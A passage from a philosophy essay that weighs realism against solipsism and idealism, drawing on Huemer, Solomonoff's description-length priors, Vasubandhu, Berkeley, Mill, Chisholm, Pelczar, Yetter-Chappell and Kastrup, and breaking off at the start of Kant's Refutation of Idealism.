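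The sceptic can build the right purpose into her hypothesis, so that it predicts exactly what I experience. Huemer compares this to pushing a bump around under a rug, since the improbability moves from the prediction to the hypothesis itself. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a brain in a vat has a 1 in 1,000 chance of coherent experience, and a normal perceiver in a world of lasting objects has a 1 in 2 chance. If the two hypotheses start out equally probable, coherent experience favours the normal perceiver by 500 to 1. If the sceptic says instead that I am a brain in a vat with coherent experience, her hypothesis predicts my experience perfectly, but it starts out only a thousandth as probable as the plain vat hypothesis. When the realist makes the same addition, her hypothesis starts out half as probable as the plain version, so the ratio is still 500 to 1.

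In a discussion of Huemer's *Knowledge, Reality, and Value*, a commenter asked why we can't compare the real-world hypothesis with the hypothesis that we live in a simulation of the real world. We can, and the two predict our experience equally well. But on Huemer's view, specifying that simulation, out of all the things a machine could have simulated, lowers the simulation hypothesis's prior probability.

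The realist also has to choose which kind of physical world to assume, since a physical world could be so chaotic that accurate perception of it would look like static. Huemer replies that realism and the brain-in-a-vat hypothesis both need lasting objects that obey laws, because vats, computers and scientists are such objects. This reply works against the brain-in-a-vat hypothesis, but not against narrow solipsism, which has no vat.

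### Counting bits

Description length makes the third sense of simplicity precise. It is the number of bits, or 0s and 1s, in the shortest computer program that produces the data. A very short program can print 01 half a million times. But if I toss a coin a million times and write down the results, almost certainly no program much shorter than the list can print it.

In the 1960s, Ray Solomonoff used this idea to give every hypothesis a starting probability, or prior. Imagine writing a program by tossing a coin for each bit. The chance of getting a particular program of *n* bits is 2<sup>-*n*</sup>, so each extra bit halves it. Solomonoff gave each program this weight. The prior weight of some data *x* is the total weight of the programs that produce it:

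weight(*x*) = sum of 2<sup>-length(*p*)</sup> over all programs *p* whose output begins with *x*

Short programs contribute most to the sum, so for a rough comparison we can look at only the shortest program of each type. The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose a record of my experience takes a million bits. One program lists the bits. Another computes a world and then reads off what I would experience in it. This second program needs 5,000 bits for the laws, 2,000 to locate the observer (which point of view in that world is mine) and 100,000 for residual noise (the details that the laws don't predict). A deceiver hypothesis adds 500 bits to describe the deceiver.

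| Hypothesis | What the program contains | Length in bits | Odds in favour of the ordinary world |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patternless stream of experience | A list of everything I experience | 1,000,000 | 2<sup>893,000</sup> to 1 |
| Ordinary world | Laws, my location and noise | 107,000 | – |
| Deceiver who imitates that world | The same, plus the deceiver | 107,500 | 2<sup>500</sup> to 1 |
| Lawful narrow solipsism | The same as for the ordinary world | 107,000 | 1 to 1 |

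The ordinary world beats the list by 893,000 bits, which gives odds in its favor with almost 269,000 digits. The deceiver's penalty is much smaller, but 2<sup>500</sup> is still about 3 followed by 150 zeros.

This answers Schwitzgebel's complaint about the size of the universe for anyone who accepts the measure. A billion galaxies add nothing to the length of the program if the same laws produce them all. The measure also ignores how long a program takes to run. A deceiver who simulates only my surroundings therefore needs much less computing but not necessarily a shorter program, and the instructions for when to fill in each detail would probably make the program longer.

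The deceiver's 500-bit penalty may not hold, because it assumes that the deceiver is added to a complete world. A sceptic who could shorten the laws by 600 bits would have the shorter program by 100 bits. Program length also depends on the programming language, and a language with a very short word for "demon" might remove the penalty. No reasonable language would remove a difference of 893,000 bits, because it would have to contain most of my experience already. Nobody can calculate the true figures, since no general method can find the shortest program for any given data.

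The last row of the table matters most for solipsism. To produce my experience as its output, the program calculates the positions of a moon and a sea. A realist thinks these calculations describe real things, but a lawful solipsist can use the same program and treat them only as a way to predict what she will experience next. Navigators similarly calculate the positions of stars as if the stars were attached to a great sphere around the earth, though they don't believe in the sphere.

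The measure therefore strongly favours world-like structure in the best account of my experience, but it doesn't settle whether that structure is real. This is the same tie that appeared in the example of the twenty predictions, where a lawful stream of experience did as well as a lawful world. If the solipsist thinks that something is actually carrying out the calculation, she has accepted that something exists beyond her consciousness. If she thinks that nothing is, she has the shortest description but no account of why my experience fits it. (Algorithmic idealists, who start from first-person states, think that such a measure needs no world behind it.)

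| Sense of simplicity | Which hypothesis wins? |
|---|---|
| Fewer things | Narrow solipsism, easily |
| Fewer kinds of thing | Narrow solipsism, or a tie with realism if experience is physical |
| Shorter description | A tie between realism and lawful narrow solipsism; a deceiver who imitates a whole world comes a little behind, and a patternless stream far behind |

Huemer's argument might help break the tie in favour of realism. Most laws that a stream of experience could follow would not make it look like a view of a world from inside a body. A solipsist's experience could have been an endless melody. The solipsist has to pick the world-like laws out of all the possible ones, while someone who believes in a world with perceivers in it expects experience to be roughly like this. This seems to be an advantage for realism, but its size depends on how probable we think each kind of law was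 to begin with, and the two sides are unlikely to agree about that.

### Why should the simpler theory be true?

The philosopher of science Bas van Fraassen doubts that simplicity has anything to do with truth. We like theories that are simple and answer the questions we care about, but in his view these qualities matter to us because of our own interests and don't make a theory more likely to be true.

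James Beebe (2017), in *Does Skepticism Presuppose Explanationism?*, replies that sceptics also rely on explanation. If I believe that an animal at the zoo is a zebra, the hypothesis that it is a mule disguised as a zebra gives me a reason to doubt, because it would explain why the animal looks like a zebra. The hypothesis that it is a lion also contradicts my belief, but it gives me no reason to doubt because it wouldn't explain what I see. Beebe thinks that a sceptical hypothesis doesn't have to contradict the belief it threatens. G. E. Moore told a story about a Duke of Devonshire who dreamt that he was speaking in the House of Lords, then woke up and found that he was. The duke's belief that he was speaking was true, but his dream was a bad reason for it.

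Beebe is right that a sceptic can't reject all appeals to explanation and then ask us to take the demon seriously because it would explain so much. But this shows only that explanations matter when we decide which doubts to consider. A sceptic could agree and still deny that the simplest explanation is the most likely one.

Mathematics gives me a reason to favour simplicity to some extent. Infinitely many programs could produce my experience, and their probabilities can't add up to more than 1. So I can't give them all the same nonzero probability, and however I divide the probability among them, very long programs must eventually get almost none. But this gives me no reason to prefer a program of 107,000 bits to one of 107,500.

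Another answer is that simpler theories have done better in the past. A solipsist doubts that the history of science happened, so she can appeal only to her own record, in which simple rules for the tide predicted more than complicated ones. That record gives her a reason to prefer simple rules for predicting experience, but no reason to believe in anything behind experience, since she has never been able to check a theory about that.

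If experience can't justify the preference for simplicity, perhaps reason can. In *The abductivist reply to skepticism* (2009), Beebe argues that most attempts to defend belief in the external world by inference to the best explanation face obvious and fatal objections. He thinks only rationalist versions can avoid them. According to rationalists such as BonJour, we can know independently of experience that good explanations are more likely to be true.

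Rationalists then have to explain what "likely" means here without appealing to how often such explanations turn out to be true, since only experience could establish that. Hasan's *In Defense of Rationalism about Abductive Inference* (2017) recommends a view that goes back to John Maynard Keynes, who thought of probability as a logical relation between evidence and a hypothesis. Huemer argues that we must know some probabilities of this kind without observation, or we couldn't know any. We can't observe a probability directly, so we would otherwise have to infer it from what we observe. But observations only support a conclusion about probability and never entail it, so we would already need to know how strongly they support it.

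This argument is persuasive, but it doesn't establish that simplicity is among the things we know in this way. Vogel accepts that the preference for simple explanations may be a part of good reasoning that has no deeper justification. He points out that scientists need it too, so a realist who relies on it assumes nothing special about the external world. The solipsist has little basis for objecting, since she relies on the same preference when she defends her view by saying how few things she believes in.

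### Sosa's dilemma

Even if simplicity is a good guide, I need some evidence to explain. Ernest Sosa thinks I can't describe that evidence in a way that helps the realist, and Carter defends him. If I describe only what I introspect now and directly recall of my earlier experience, I don't have enough patterns to support a theory as rich as the ordinary view of the world. If I describe more, I have to assume things about the world I am trying to infer.

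Carter applies this to the idea that flat objects don't appear to roll because they don't roll. To understand that idea, I need to know what flatness and rolling are as properties of things in space. He doubts that I could learn what they are from patterns in my visual field without ever having encountered a world.

He may be right about where I got these ideas. But I can understand what rolling is without assuming that anything rolls, and Schwitzgebel and Moore allow the solipsist to use the concepts she already has. Memory is a bigger problem for the realist. Hasan's argument needs a series of views that change as I move, and a single moment contains no such series. Sosa's dilemma therefore seems decisive against anyone who starts from the present moment alone. It is much weaker against someone who can remember the past half hour, which is long enough to turn a matchbox over and notice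 how its apparent shape changes.

Sosa also points out that most people have never made such an inference. If their belief in tables depended on it, they would be like someone who guesses a theorem that she could have proved. Carter concludes that we know about tables through perception, without inference. He thinks inference to the best explanation helps later, once we know a good deal through our senses. On his view, we can then conclude that our senses are reliable, because their reliability best explains how we gained that knowledge.

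### Does consciousness even the score?

These arguments concern the order in my experience and take for granted that I have experience at all. In an online exchange about solipsism, one writer argued that this leaves out the solipsist's main advantage. Materialists, who think that everything is physical, have to accept that physical processes produce consciousness, though nobody has satisfactorily explained how. A solipsist starts with consciousness, so she doesn't have to explain it, but she has trouble explaining why experience is so orderly and why other people seem so much like her. The writer concluded that the contest is closer than most people think, without claiming that solipsism wins.

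One commenter replied that the two problems differ in size. If only my mind existed, I could experience anything, and orderly experiences are a tiny fraction of the possibilities. Another said that failing to explain something is weak evidence that no explanation exists. Someone who had never heard of electricity couldn't explain how a laptop proves theorems, but it does. The writer answered that explaining how a machine processes information is a different task from explaining why anything feels like something.

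The first reply defeats a solipsist who posits no laws. A solipsist who does posit laws can match the realist's account of order by using the same program, but then she loses her advantage in explaining consciousness. The program calculates a moon and a sea, and it has to turn those calculations into sights and sounds, because its output is her experience. So she needs the same step from physics to experience as the materialist, even if she calls it a rule of calculation. She could avoid it by finding laws that connect experiences directly to one another, but nobody has found any that predict the tide as well as laws about the moon do.

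Another commenter expected a solipsist to arrive at the same laws of physics as everyone else and saw little reason to call what those laws describe "mental". But someone who finds consciousness easier to accept than matter doesn't have to be a solipsist, because she can believe that reality is mental and contains many minds.

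## How do idealists explain a world that surprises us?

Most idealists agree with realists that the tide comes in whether or not I expect it, that everyone on the beach sees it come in, and that someone who expects a rock to be dry at noon can be wrong. A realist explains this by saying that there is a sea. An idealist can say so too, but then has to explain, using only minds and their experiences, what the sea is and why it behaves so regularly.

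### Vasubandhu's dreams and ghosts

The Buddhist philosopher Vasubandhu, who lived in India around the fourth or fifth century, wrote the short *Twenty Verses* and a commentary on it. Silk (2016), in *Materials Toward the Study of Vasubandhu's Viṁśikā (I)*, translates the work's thesis as the claim that the world is "Manifestation-Only". On this view, the external objects we seem to experience don't exist. Vasubandhu compares us to people with an eye disease who see two moons, or hairs that aren't there.

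An imagined opponent raises four objections. If no object causes an experience, why does it occur in one place and not everywhere? Why does it occur only at certain times? Why does everyone present have it, when only the person with the eye disease sees the hairs? And why do ordinary things have practical effects, when food in a dream doesn't relieve hunger?

Vasubandhu answers with examples. In a dream, I see a village at a particular place and time, though no village is there. Hungry ghosts, which Buddhists believe some people become after death because of their past deeds, all see a river of pus guarded by men with staffs and swords. An erotic dream can make a man ejaculate although he is alone. Hell has all four features, because its inmates all see the same guardians, dogs and crows at the same place and time, and suffer from their attacks, though Vasubandhu thinks these tormentors are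 unreal.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on Vasubandhu explains that his examples are counterexamples. The opponent claims that mere appearances can't be tied to a place, shared or effective, so one appearance of each kind is enough to refute him. But only the examples from dreams will persuade someone who doesn't believe in hungry ghosts and hells, and those examples establish less than Vasubandhu needs. A dream village stays in one place while the dream lasts, but I can't rely on finding it there the next night the way I can with the rock on the beach.

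The opponent also suggests that the guardians of hell are real. Vasubandhu replies that they would then suffer on the burning iron ground themselves and be unable to torture anyone. The opponent answers that the inmates' past deeds might create physical guardians who don't suffer. Both agree that deeds leave traces in the mind of whoever did them, much as a scent stays in cloth, so Vasubandhu asks why the result should appear anywhere except where the trace is. If the inmates' minds are responsible for the guardians anyway, it is simpler to leave out the guardians' bodies. This reasoning applies well beyond hell, because many Buddhists thought that past deeds also shape the world into which people are born.

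So far Vasubandhu has argued only that there might be no external objects. To show that there are none, he argues that nobody can say what they would consist of. Suppose they consist of atoms without parts. If six atoms surround another and each touches it on a different side, the one in the middle has six parts after all. If they all touch it at the same place, all seven are in one place, and a heap of atoms is no bigger than a single atom. Suppose instead that a whole object is one thing without parts. Then a single step would take me across an entire field, and I couldn't see the front of anything without also seeing the back.

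This was a serious problem for his opponents, who believed in partless atoms and couldn't agree on how the atoms combined. Realists now have better answers. Particles can form a solid object without touching, because forces hold them apart, and a thing can have a left and a right side without being made of smaller pieces.

Vasubandhu was not a solipsist. When the opponent asks how a good or bad teacher can influence anyone if there are no voices or bodies, he replies that minds affect one another directly, because an experience in one stream of consciousness brings about an experience in another. He explains the slaughter of a ram the same way, saying that something in the butcher's mind interrupts the life of the ram's mind. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy presents this as an argument from simplicity. We ordinarily think that your mind moves your mouth, your mouth moves the air,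 the air moves my eardrum, and my ear affects my mind. Since nobody has a good account of how minds and bodies affect each other, Vasubandhu keeps the two minds and removes the physical steps between them.

However, the physical things Vasubandhu removes help explain what we experience. If I put wax in my ears, I can't hear you, and the air and the eardrum explain why. Vasubandhu has to say instead that whenever I seem to have wax in my ears, your mind loses this particular influence on mine, which his view allows but gave him no reason to expect.

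In Vasubandhu's *Twenty Verses*, an experience arises when a seed in a person's stream of mind ripens. His *Thirty Verses* places such seeds in a store consciousness, which holds the seeds of all my future experiences and gains new ones whenever I do something morally significant. If I expect water and see a dry rock, a seed I knew nothing about has ripened. The seeds are independent of my will and consciousness, so Vasubandhu already accepts the conclusion of the argument from prediction error, and the argument doesn't count against him.

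Vasubandhu has more trouble explaining why the tide is the same for everyone. If you and I see high water at the same moment, the karmic seeds that produce our experiences must ripen together. He says that the inmates of hell see the same guardians because they did similar things in the past. Similar actions might explain a shared punishment, but it is hard to see how they would explain a high tide every twelve hours and twenty-five minutes.

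Vasubandhu denies that any object exists independently of every mind. But he also thinks "mind" misdescribes reality at the deepest level, which only a buddha can know and nobody can put into words. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares this with Kant's belief in unknowable things in themselves, and concludes that Vasubandhu is an idealist about everything language can describe.

### To be is to be perceived

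George Berkeley, in *A Treatise Concerning the Principles of Human Knowledge* (1710), thought he could prove idealism by asking what "exist" means. When he says that his writing table exists, he means that he sees and feels it. If he says this outside his study, he means that he would perceive the table if he were there, or that some other mind perceives it now. He can find no other meaning in the word when he applies it to things we perceive with the senses.

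His first argument starts from the premise that we perceive houses, mountains and rivers with the senses. But all we perceive with the senses is our own ideas, by which he means sensations and the like. An idea can't exist unless someone perceives it, just as a pain can't exist unless someone feels it. So houses, mountains and rivers can't exist unperceived. Their *esse* is *percipi*, meaning that for them, to be is to be perceived. On this view, an apple is a certain colour, taste, smell, shape and texture that we have found together and given one name.

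The obvious reply is that we perceive houses by means of ideas, which are copies of something outside the mind. Berkeley answers that "an idea can be like nothing but an idea". He thinks it makes no sense to say that a colour resembles something invisible. His opponents admitted that colours and tastes exist only in the mind, but thought that shape, size and motion belong to matter. Berkeley replies that he can't imagine a shape without colour or some other sensory quality. He also points out that apparent shape and size change with the observer's position, just as apparent colours and tastes change with the observer's condition. He admits that this variation shows only that the senses don't tell us a thing's true shape, not that it has none.

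Berkeley also anticipates the underdetermination argument. He says that a mind with all my sensations, but no bodies causing them, would have as much reason as I do to believe in bodies. A sceptic would suspend judgement here, but Berkeley concludes that I should stop believing in bodies, since even people who believe in matter admit that they don't understand how it could produce an idea in a mind. But matter could be a useful explanation even if it is incomplete, just as a doctor can know that a drug relieves pain before anyone knows how.

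### The tree nobody thinks of

Berkeley then offers to rest his whole case on one challenge. He will give it up if I can even conceive of a sensible object existing outside every mind. If I imagine trees in a park with nobody there to see them, he replies that I am still thinking of the trees. To meet his challenge, I would have to conceive of something that nobody is conceiving of, which he calls a contradiction.

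The usual objection, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *George Berkeley* credits to George Pitcher, is that Berkeley confuses a thought with what the thought is about. To imagine a lonely tree, I need a thought in my mind, but in the scene I imagine, nobody is thinking of the tree. A novelist can likewise write about a letter that nobody ever reads, and the letter stays unread in the story however many people read the novel. A 2023 article, *Berkeley's Master Argument*, finds this objection not quite correct as it stands and traces Berkeley's mistake to an equivocation, an expression that changes meaning during the argument.

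Kenneth Winkler reads Berkeley more generously, as arguing that I have never experienced anything as unperceived and so have nothing from which to form an idea of an unperceived thing. This is a better argument, but it works only if all my thoughts consist of ideas copied from experience, and someone who believes in matter needn't accept that.

*Bishop's Church* compares Berkeley's reasoning to the paradox of knowability, a puzzle in logic. Suppose there is some truth nobody knows, such as the exact number of pebbles on a certain beach. Then it is true that there are, say, 80,412,006 pebbles *and nobody knows it*. Nobody could know that whole statement, because anyone who knew the first half would make the second half false. So if every truth can be known, every truth is already known. Most people conclude that some truths can't be known, and a realist can treat Berkeley's challenge in the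 same way. There are plenty of trees that nobody has ever thought of, even though I can't give an example without thinking of it.

### From involuntary ideas to God

If nothing exists except minds and their ideas, something still has to explain why I see what I see. Berkeley reasons as follows.

1. My ideas keep changing, so something must cause them.
2. Other ideas can't be the cause. An idea contains only what I perceive in it, and I perceive no power or activity in any idea.
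3. Matter can't be the cause, because there isn't any.
4. So the cause must be something active that has ideas, which is a mind or "spirit".
5. I can call up and dismiss the ideas of my imagination at will, but when I open my eyes in daylight, I can't choose what I will see.
6. So some other mind produces the ideas of my senses.
7. These ideas are so orderly and so useful to us that the mind must be wise and benevolent, and Berkeley identifies it with God.

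Locke made the same observation about daylight and inferred an outside object. Berkeley infers an outside mind because he thinks he has already ruled out everything else. A narrow solipsist can give him the same answers she gave Descartes and Locke, that an experience may have no cause, or that another experience may cause it.

The sixth step is the weakest. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that it depends on a hidden assumption that a mind can cause something only by consciously willing it. Descartes used much the same assumption to dismiss his unknown faculty, and it is no easier to believe here. Dreams make the difficulty worse, because I don't choose my nightmares either. Berkeley has to say either that God sends them or that my own mind can produce ideas against my will. If he says the second, he can't infer that another mind causes an idea just because I didn't will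 it.

Berkeley's idealism leaves room for learning. He calls the regular ways in which God produces our ideas the laws of nature. We learn them by experience, as we learn that food nourishes and fire warms. Someone who works out when the tide rises and falls has learned one of these regularities. Without them, Berkeley says, a grown man would be as helpless as a newborn baby.

An objector asked why a watch has works inside if ideas have no power to do anything. God could show us moving hands without any wheels behind them, yet when a watch goes wrong, the watchmaker usually finds a fault in the works. Berkeley answered that God follows general rules so that we can make predictions. Anyone who opens a working watch will therefore see wheels, and anyone who repairs a broken watch's wheels will see its hands move properly again. His answer implies, however, that the wheels only accompany the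 movement of the hands and never cause it.

### The crooked oar

Berkeley is often accused of making the world imaginary. He replies that he can tell real things from imagined ones as well as anyone. The ideas of sense are stronger, more orderly and more coherent than those of imagination, and they depend less on the person who has them. In his *Three Dialogues* (1713), he adds that we could tell even a very vivid dream from reality, because it wouldn't connect with what came before and after it in our lives.

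Error is harder to explain. An oar with one end in the water looks crooked. If the oar I see is made of ideas, and I can't be wrong about the ideas I have, how can I be wrong about the oar? Berkeley's spokesman Philonous answers that the man who sees it this way "is not mistaken with regard to the ideas he actually perceives". The man's mistake is to infer that the oar will still look crooked when he lifts it out, or that it will feel crooked when he runs his hand along it. Someone who thinks the moon is a foot wide is also wrong about what he would see from closer up. So is someone who feels no motion under his feet and infers that he wouldn't see the earth move if he watched it from another planet.

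For Berkeley, a mistake about the physical world is a false expectation about experience. Prediction error therefore doesn't count against his idealism, because it is what he takes such mistakes to be. When a man lifts an oar that looked bent in the water and sees that it is straight, he learns what God's rules had already determined he would see.

### The table in the empty study

Berkeley's two explanations of the table in his empty study lead to different views. If the table exists only in the sense that he *would* see it if he went in, then nobody perceives it while the study is empty. By his own principle, it stops existing when he leaves and exists again when he opens the door. This doesn't seem to trouble him much in the *Principles*, but in the *Dialogues* he says that God perceives things when we don't.

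Berkeley's appeal to God creates its own difficulties. Berkeley says that God has no sensations, so God can't have my idea of the table. God also has ideas of everything possible, including tables that nobody ever made. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy offers a repair based on the work of several commentators. A table exists at a given time if God has an idea of it and has, with that idea, decided that anyone suitably placed at that time will experience a table. This distinguishes real tables from merely possible ones. It also makes a table's existence depend mostly on what people would experience, with God ensuring that they would experience it.

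In the *Dialogues*, Philonous explains that when he says things can't exist outside the mind, he means outside *all* minds. He accepts that they exist outside his own, since he finds by experience that they are independent of it. Berkeley therefore accepts that things are independent of his own will and consciousness but denies that they are independent of every mind, so the argument from prediction error doesn't count against his view. But experience directly supports only independence from his will. He infers independence from his consciousness by arguing that another mind must be at work.

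Berkeley's God plays the same role as a demon who imagines a whole world and gives me experiences to match, but this God deceives nobody. The demon deceives me if I believe in tables made of matter and there are none. But if a table just is a pattern in the ideas that God gives us, I am right to believe in it.

### Mill's white paper

John Stuart Mill (1865), in *The Psychological Theory of the Belief in an External World*, keeps Berkeley's first account of the table but leaves out God. He sees a piece of white paper on a table and goes into another room, where he no longer has the sensations. He believes that he would have them again if he went back, and that this has been true at every moment since he left. In his view, his belief that the paper is still there consists only of this. He defines matter as "a Permanent Possibility of Sensation".

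Mill explains how people could come to believe in matter without perceiving anything except their own sensations. We can expect sensations we are not having, and things we regularly experience together become hard to think of apart. Sensations also come in groups, so when we see an orange, we expect a certain smell, weight and taste. The possibility of having these sensations remains when we are not having them, and we gradually come to think of such possibilities as more real than the sensations.

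We also find that the laws of nature rarely connect one sensation directly with another. The fire goes out while everyone is asleep, and the corn ripens with nobody in the field. In these cases, what anyone *could* experience changes, so we come to think of causes as belonging to the possibilities. This answers the problem raised by Hume's porter, at least as a description, because Mill doesn't need a law that connects the sight of a high fire directly with the sight of a low one.

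Finally, other people share the same possibilities of sensation as me, even though they don't have my sensations. Two people at opposite ends of a room never have quite the same view of the paper, but either of them could go and look at it from the other's place. Mill says this sharing of possibilities puts "the final seal" on our belief in an external world.

He may well be right about how the belief arises. But as the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mind and matter* observes, explaining our notion of matter this way doesn't rule out that matter exists and causes our sensations. Similarly, a psychologist could explain why children believe their parents exist without giving any reason to doubt that they do.

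A reviewer in The Spectator raised another difficulty in June 1865, asking why a baby doesn't think of its hunger as external, as it does of milk, when hunger also returns regularly and without any conscious preparation. Mill can answer that other people could taste the milk but nobody else could feel the baby's hunger. This distinction seems right, but it relies on other people, whom Mill, like anyone else, knows only through his own sensations. Russell rejected the argument from ten people round a dinner table for the same reason. Mill also could not apply his method to the mind itself. Ryan notes in *Mill on Hamilton's Philosophy* that Mill tried to analyse personal identity in similar terms and admitted that he had failed.

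Mill describes possibilities of sensation as "independent of our will, our presence, and everything which belongs to us". He believes that Calcutta would still exist if every inhabitant died, because anyone who then arrived there would have the usual sensations. His view accepts the first two grades of independence. A failed prediction is therefore no evidence against it, because the failure means only that I expected one sensation when a different one was possible.

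Mill's view may even meet the literal definition of the third grade. If no creature had ever evolved and there were no God, it could still be true that anyone who came to Mars would see a rock, and no mind would perceive or sustain that fact. Most realists would still be dissatisfied, because they believe that a rock is there, while Mill claims only that someone would see one.

### Chisholm's objection

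In the first half of the twentieth century, phenomenalists such as A. J. Ayer and C. I. Lewis turned Mill's proposal into a claim about what statements mean. For them, "there is a doorknob in front of me" means, among other things, that if I seem to reach out in a certain way, I will seem to feel something hard and round.

Roderick Chisholm argued in 1948 that no such translation can work. His argument relies on a rule of logic that if one statement entails another, it still does when we add information. "Rex is a dog" entails "Rex is an animal", and so does "Rex is a dog and Rex is asleep". The same rule applies to the doorknob.

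1. Suppose that "there is a doorknob in front of me" entails "if I seem to reach for it, I will seem to feel something hard".
2. Then "there is a doorknob in front of me and my hand is completely numb" must entail the same thing.
3. But if my hand is numb, I will seem to reach for the doorknob and feel nothing.
4. So the first statement doesn't entail anything about what I will feel.

The phenomenalist will want to add "provided that my hand isn't numb". But a hand is a physical object, so she has to translate that condition into statements about experience too. "My hand is numb" might mean that if I seem to see a pin go in, I will feel no pain. That is true only if I am not hallucinating the pin, and she can't say what a hallucination is without mentioning pins or brains. Each condition she translates introduces another that she still has to translate.

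Lewis replied that his statements were only about what was probable. A probability can change when we learn more, so a doorknob could make it likely that I will feel something hard, even though a doorknob and a numb hand together make it unlikely. This reply avoids the simple form of the argument. But Lewis then has to explain why the feeling is likely, and the natural answer is that hands usually work.

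Chisholm's objection is very strong against anyone who tries to translate physical statements one at a time, but it doesn't establish that physical objects are more than patterns in possible experience. Similarly, nobody can translate "inflation rose in March" into a list of particular purchases, because endlessly many different lists would make it true, yet inflation is nothing more than what people charge and pay.

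The other common objection is that Mill gives no account of what makes his possibilities of sensation true. A lump of sugar would dissolve if I put it in water, and chemists can explain this by describing the sugar as it is now, while dry. But if nobody was looking at the rock at three this morning, what makes it true that I would have seen water over it if I had looked? A realist says that there was water over the rock. Berkeley says that God had decided what to show me. Mill can say only that sensations follow this pattern. On Mill's view, when the fire burns down in an empty room, one unfelt possibility of warmth replaces another, and nothing else happens. Isaiah Berlin objected in 1950 that when we say that something exists, we are describing what is there, and no set of statements about what *would* happen can replace that.

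### Pelczar's chances

Michael Pelczar revives Mill's view in *Phenomenalism* (2023), but he doesn't try to translate sentences about physical things into sentences about experience. His theory is about what physical things are, not what sentences about them mean, so Chisholm's argument doesn't directly affect it. On his view, the physical world is a potential for experience. There are objective probabilities that certain experiences will occur if others do, and rocks and tides exist because these probabilities fit together in the right way.

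Pelczar accepts that nothing physical lies behind these probabilities. If physicists can accept a chance with no further explanation, perhaps a phenomenalist can too. On the usual understanding of quantum physics, a radium atom has an even chance of decaying within about 1,600 years, and nothing inside it determines when it will decay. But that chance belongs to an atom, whereas Pelczar's chances have to exist before there are any atoms for them to belong to.

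A realist can also ask why the chances are so orderly. The shortest description of them all would presumably include a moon and a sea, as the lawful solipsist's program did. Unlike the solipsist, Pelczar can say that there really is a moon, since he takes a moon to be nothing more than the right sort of pattern in the chances. But it is still remarkable that countless basic chances fit together exactly as if there were an ordinary moon, and a realist needs no such coincidence.

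Like Mill, Pelczar accepts that the world is independent of my will and consciousness, and he can say that the potential for experience would exist in a universe with nobody in it. So he has no reason to resist the argument from prediction error. He can also distinguish two kinds of surprise. I may have misjudged the chances, and so been wrong about the world, or I may have judged them correctly and been unlucky.

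### A tapestry of experience

In *The View from Everywhere* (2025), Helen Yetter-Chappell defends an idealism much like Berkeley's but without God. She wants objects to exist even when nobody perceives them. On her view, the physical world is a unity of experience, which she compares to a tapestry. Its threads are experiences of colour, shape, warmth and so on, including how each thing appears from every point of view. They are joined into one world by the same sort of relation that joins the sight and sound of a wave in my experience.

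Unlike Berkeley's God, the tapestry doesn't think, want or decide anything. It changes according to the laws of nature. When I look at a tree, part of the tapestry also becomes part of my experience, so I am in direct contact with the tree. When I leave, the tree's colours and shapes remain in the tapestry. This avoids the complaint against Mill, because the unseen tree consists of actual experience and doesn't depend on what anyone would see if they looked.

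Yetter-Chappell's idealism requires an enormous quantity of experience that no creature ever has. It must include, for example, how the back of every pebble on the seabed looks from every angle. If we measure simplicity by how few things a theory posits, this theory is far from simple. Yetter-Chappell can reply, as realists do to the solipsist, that a few laws govern all of this experience.

The tapestry is independent of my will and of every human and animal mind. I have met only a few of its threads, so she would expect some of my predictions to fail. Whether her world is independent of *every* mind depends on what counts as a mind. If a mind has to think or act, then the tapestry isn't one, and on her view rocks could exist without any minds, but if any unified experience is a mind, the whole physical world is inside one.

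### One mind divided

In *The Idea of the World* (2019), Bernardo Kastrup argues that there is only one mind, the universe itself, and that people and animals are parts of it that have become cut off from the rest. He compares this with dissociative identity disorder, in which one person seems to have several distinct personalities, or "alters", who may not know one another's thoughts. In his view, the physical world is how the mental activity outside us appears to us. Kastrup compares our senses to the dials in a cockpit, which give a pilot useful information about the weather without looking anything like it. The cognitive scientist Donald Hoffman similarly compares our senses to the icons on a computer screen.

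Kastrup thinks other people are conscious in the same way that I am, so his view is not wide solipsism, though it may sound like it. If I heard a scream at the dentist's, he would agree with the realist that somebody is probably in pain.

Kastrup's best evidence is that dissociation can have measurable effects. In 2015, Hans Strasburger and Bruno Waldvogel described a German woman with several personalities, some sighted and some blind. Her brain showed the normal electrical response to visual patterns when a sighted personality was in control, but not when a blind one was, even though her eyes were open. The case suggests that one part of a mind can lack experiences available to another. But all her personalities shared a single living brain, which may well explain how they could separate, so the case is weak evidence that a mind with no brain could divide into billions of creatures.

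Kastrup also has to explain how one subject can become many. If the universal mind has every experience, it has my toothache, and it isn't clear how the same mind can also lack a toothache as the person sitting next to me. Kastrup calls the process dissociation, and dissociation in people is a partial example of it, but nobody has yet explained how it happens even in people.

He explains the order of nature by saying that the universal mind acts by instinct. It doesn't plan the tides, as Berkeley's God does, but behaves regularly because that is its nature. He therefore doesn't have to explain why such a mind would want tides, but he also loses most of what made "mind" informative as an explanation. Berkeley could say that God keeps to rules for our benefit, whereas positing an instinct that follows the equations of physics leads to the same predictions as physics.

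Kastrup accepts that the world is independent of my will and my individual consciousness, but denies that anything is independent of every mind. On his view, a failed prediction means that something happened in the part of the universal mind that I am cut off from. Realists can't point to an experience that Kastrup wouldn't also expect, so they have to argue that their explanation is better. Kastrup thinks his is better because it starts with consciousness and doesn't have to explain how matter could produce it, though he does have to explain why a mind would look so much like matter.

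## Does awareness of oneself already require a world?

Realists and idealists usually assume that I know my own experience, and disagree about what lies behind it. Immanuel Kant thought this assumption conceded too much to the sceptic. He argued that I could not know the order of my own experiences unless I perceived things outside me. If he was right, a solipsist who knows that she was cold this morning and is warm now depends for that knowledge on the world she claims to doubt.

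Philosophers call this a transcendental argument. It starts from something the sceptic accepts, usually a fact about her own mind, and claims that this would be impossible unless something she doubts were true. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transcendental Arguments* explains that "impossible" has to mean more than "contrary to the laws of nature". Telling a solipsist that she could not hear without air would not persuade her, because she doubts that there is any air.

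If such an argument succeeded, it would establish more than an inference to the best explanation can. It would show that a mind with experiences like mine could not exist without a world, so there would be no rival explanations to compare.

### Kant's proof

Kant's *Refutation of Idealism* is a few pages he added to the second edition of his *Critique of Pure Reason* in 1787. In it, he argues against Descartes's position that "I am" is certain while the existence of things in space is open to doubt. Kant thought this position was reasonable as long as no one had proved that such things exist, but he also thought it a scandal that philosophers still had to take their existence on faith. His proof is one paragraph long, and he corrected one of its sentences in the preface. It runs roughly as follows.

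1. I am aware of my existence in time. For example, I know that some of my experiences came before others.
2. I can determine when something happened only by reference to something persistent that I perceive.
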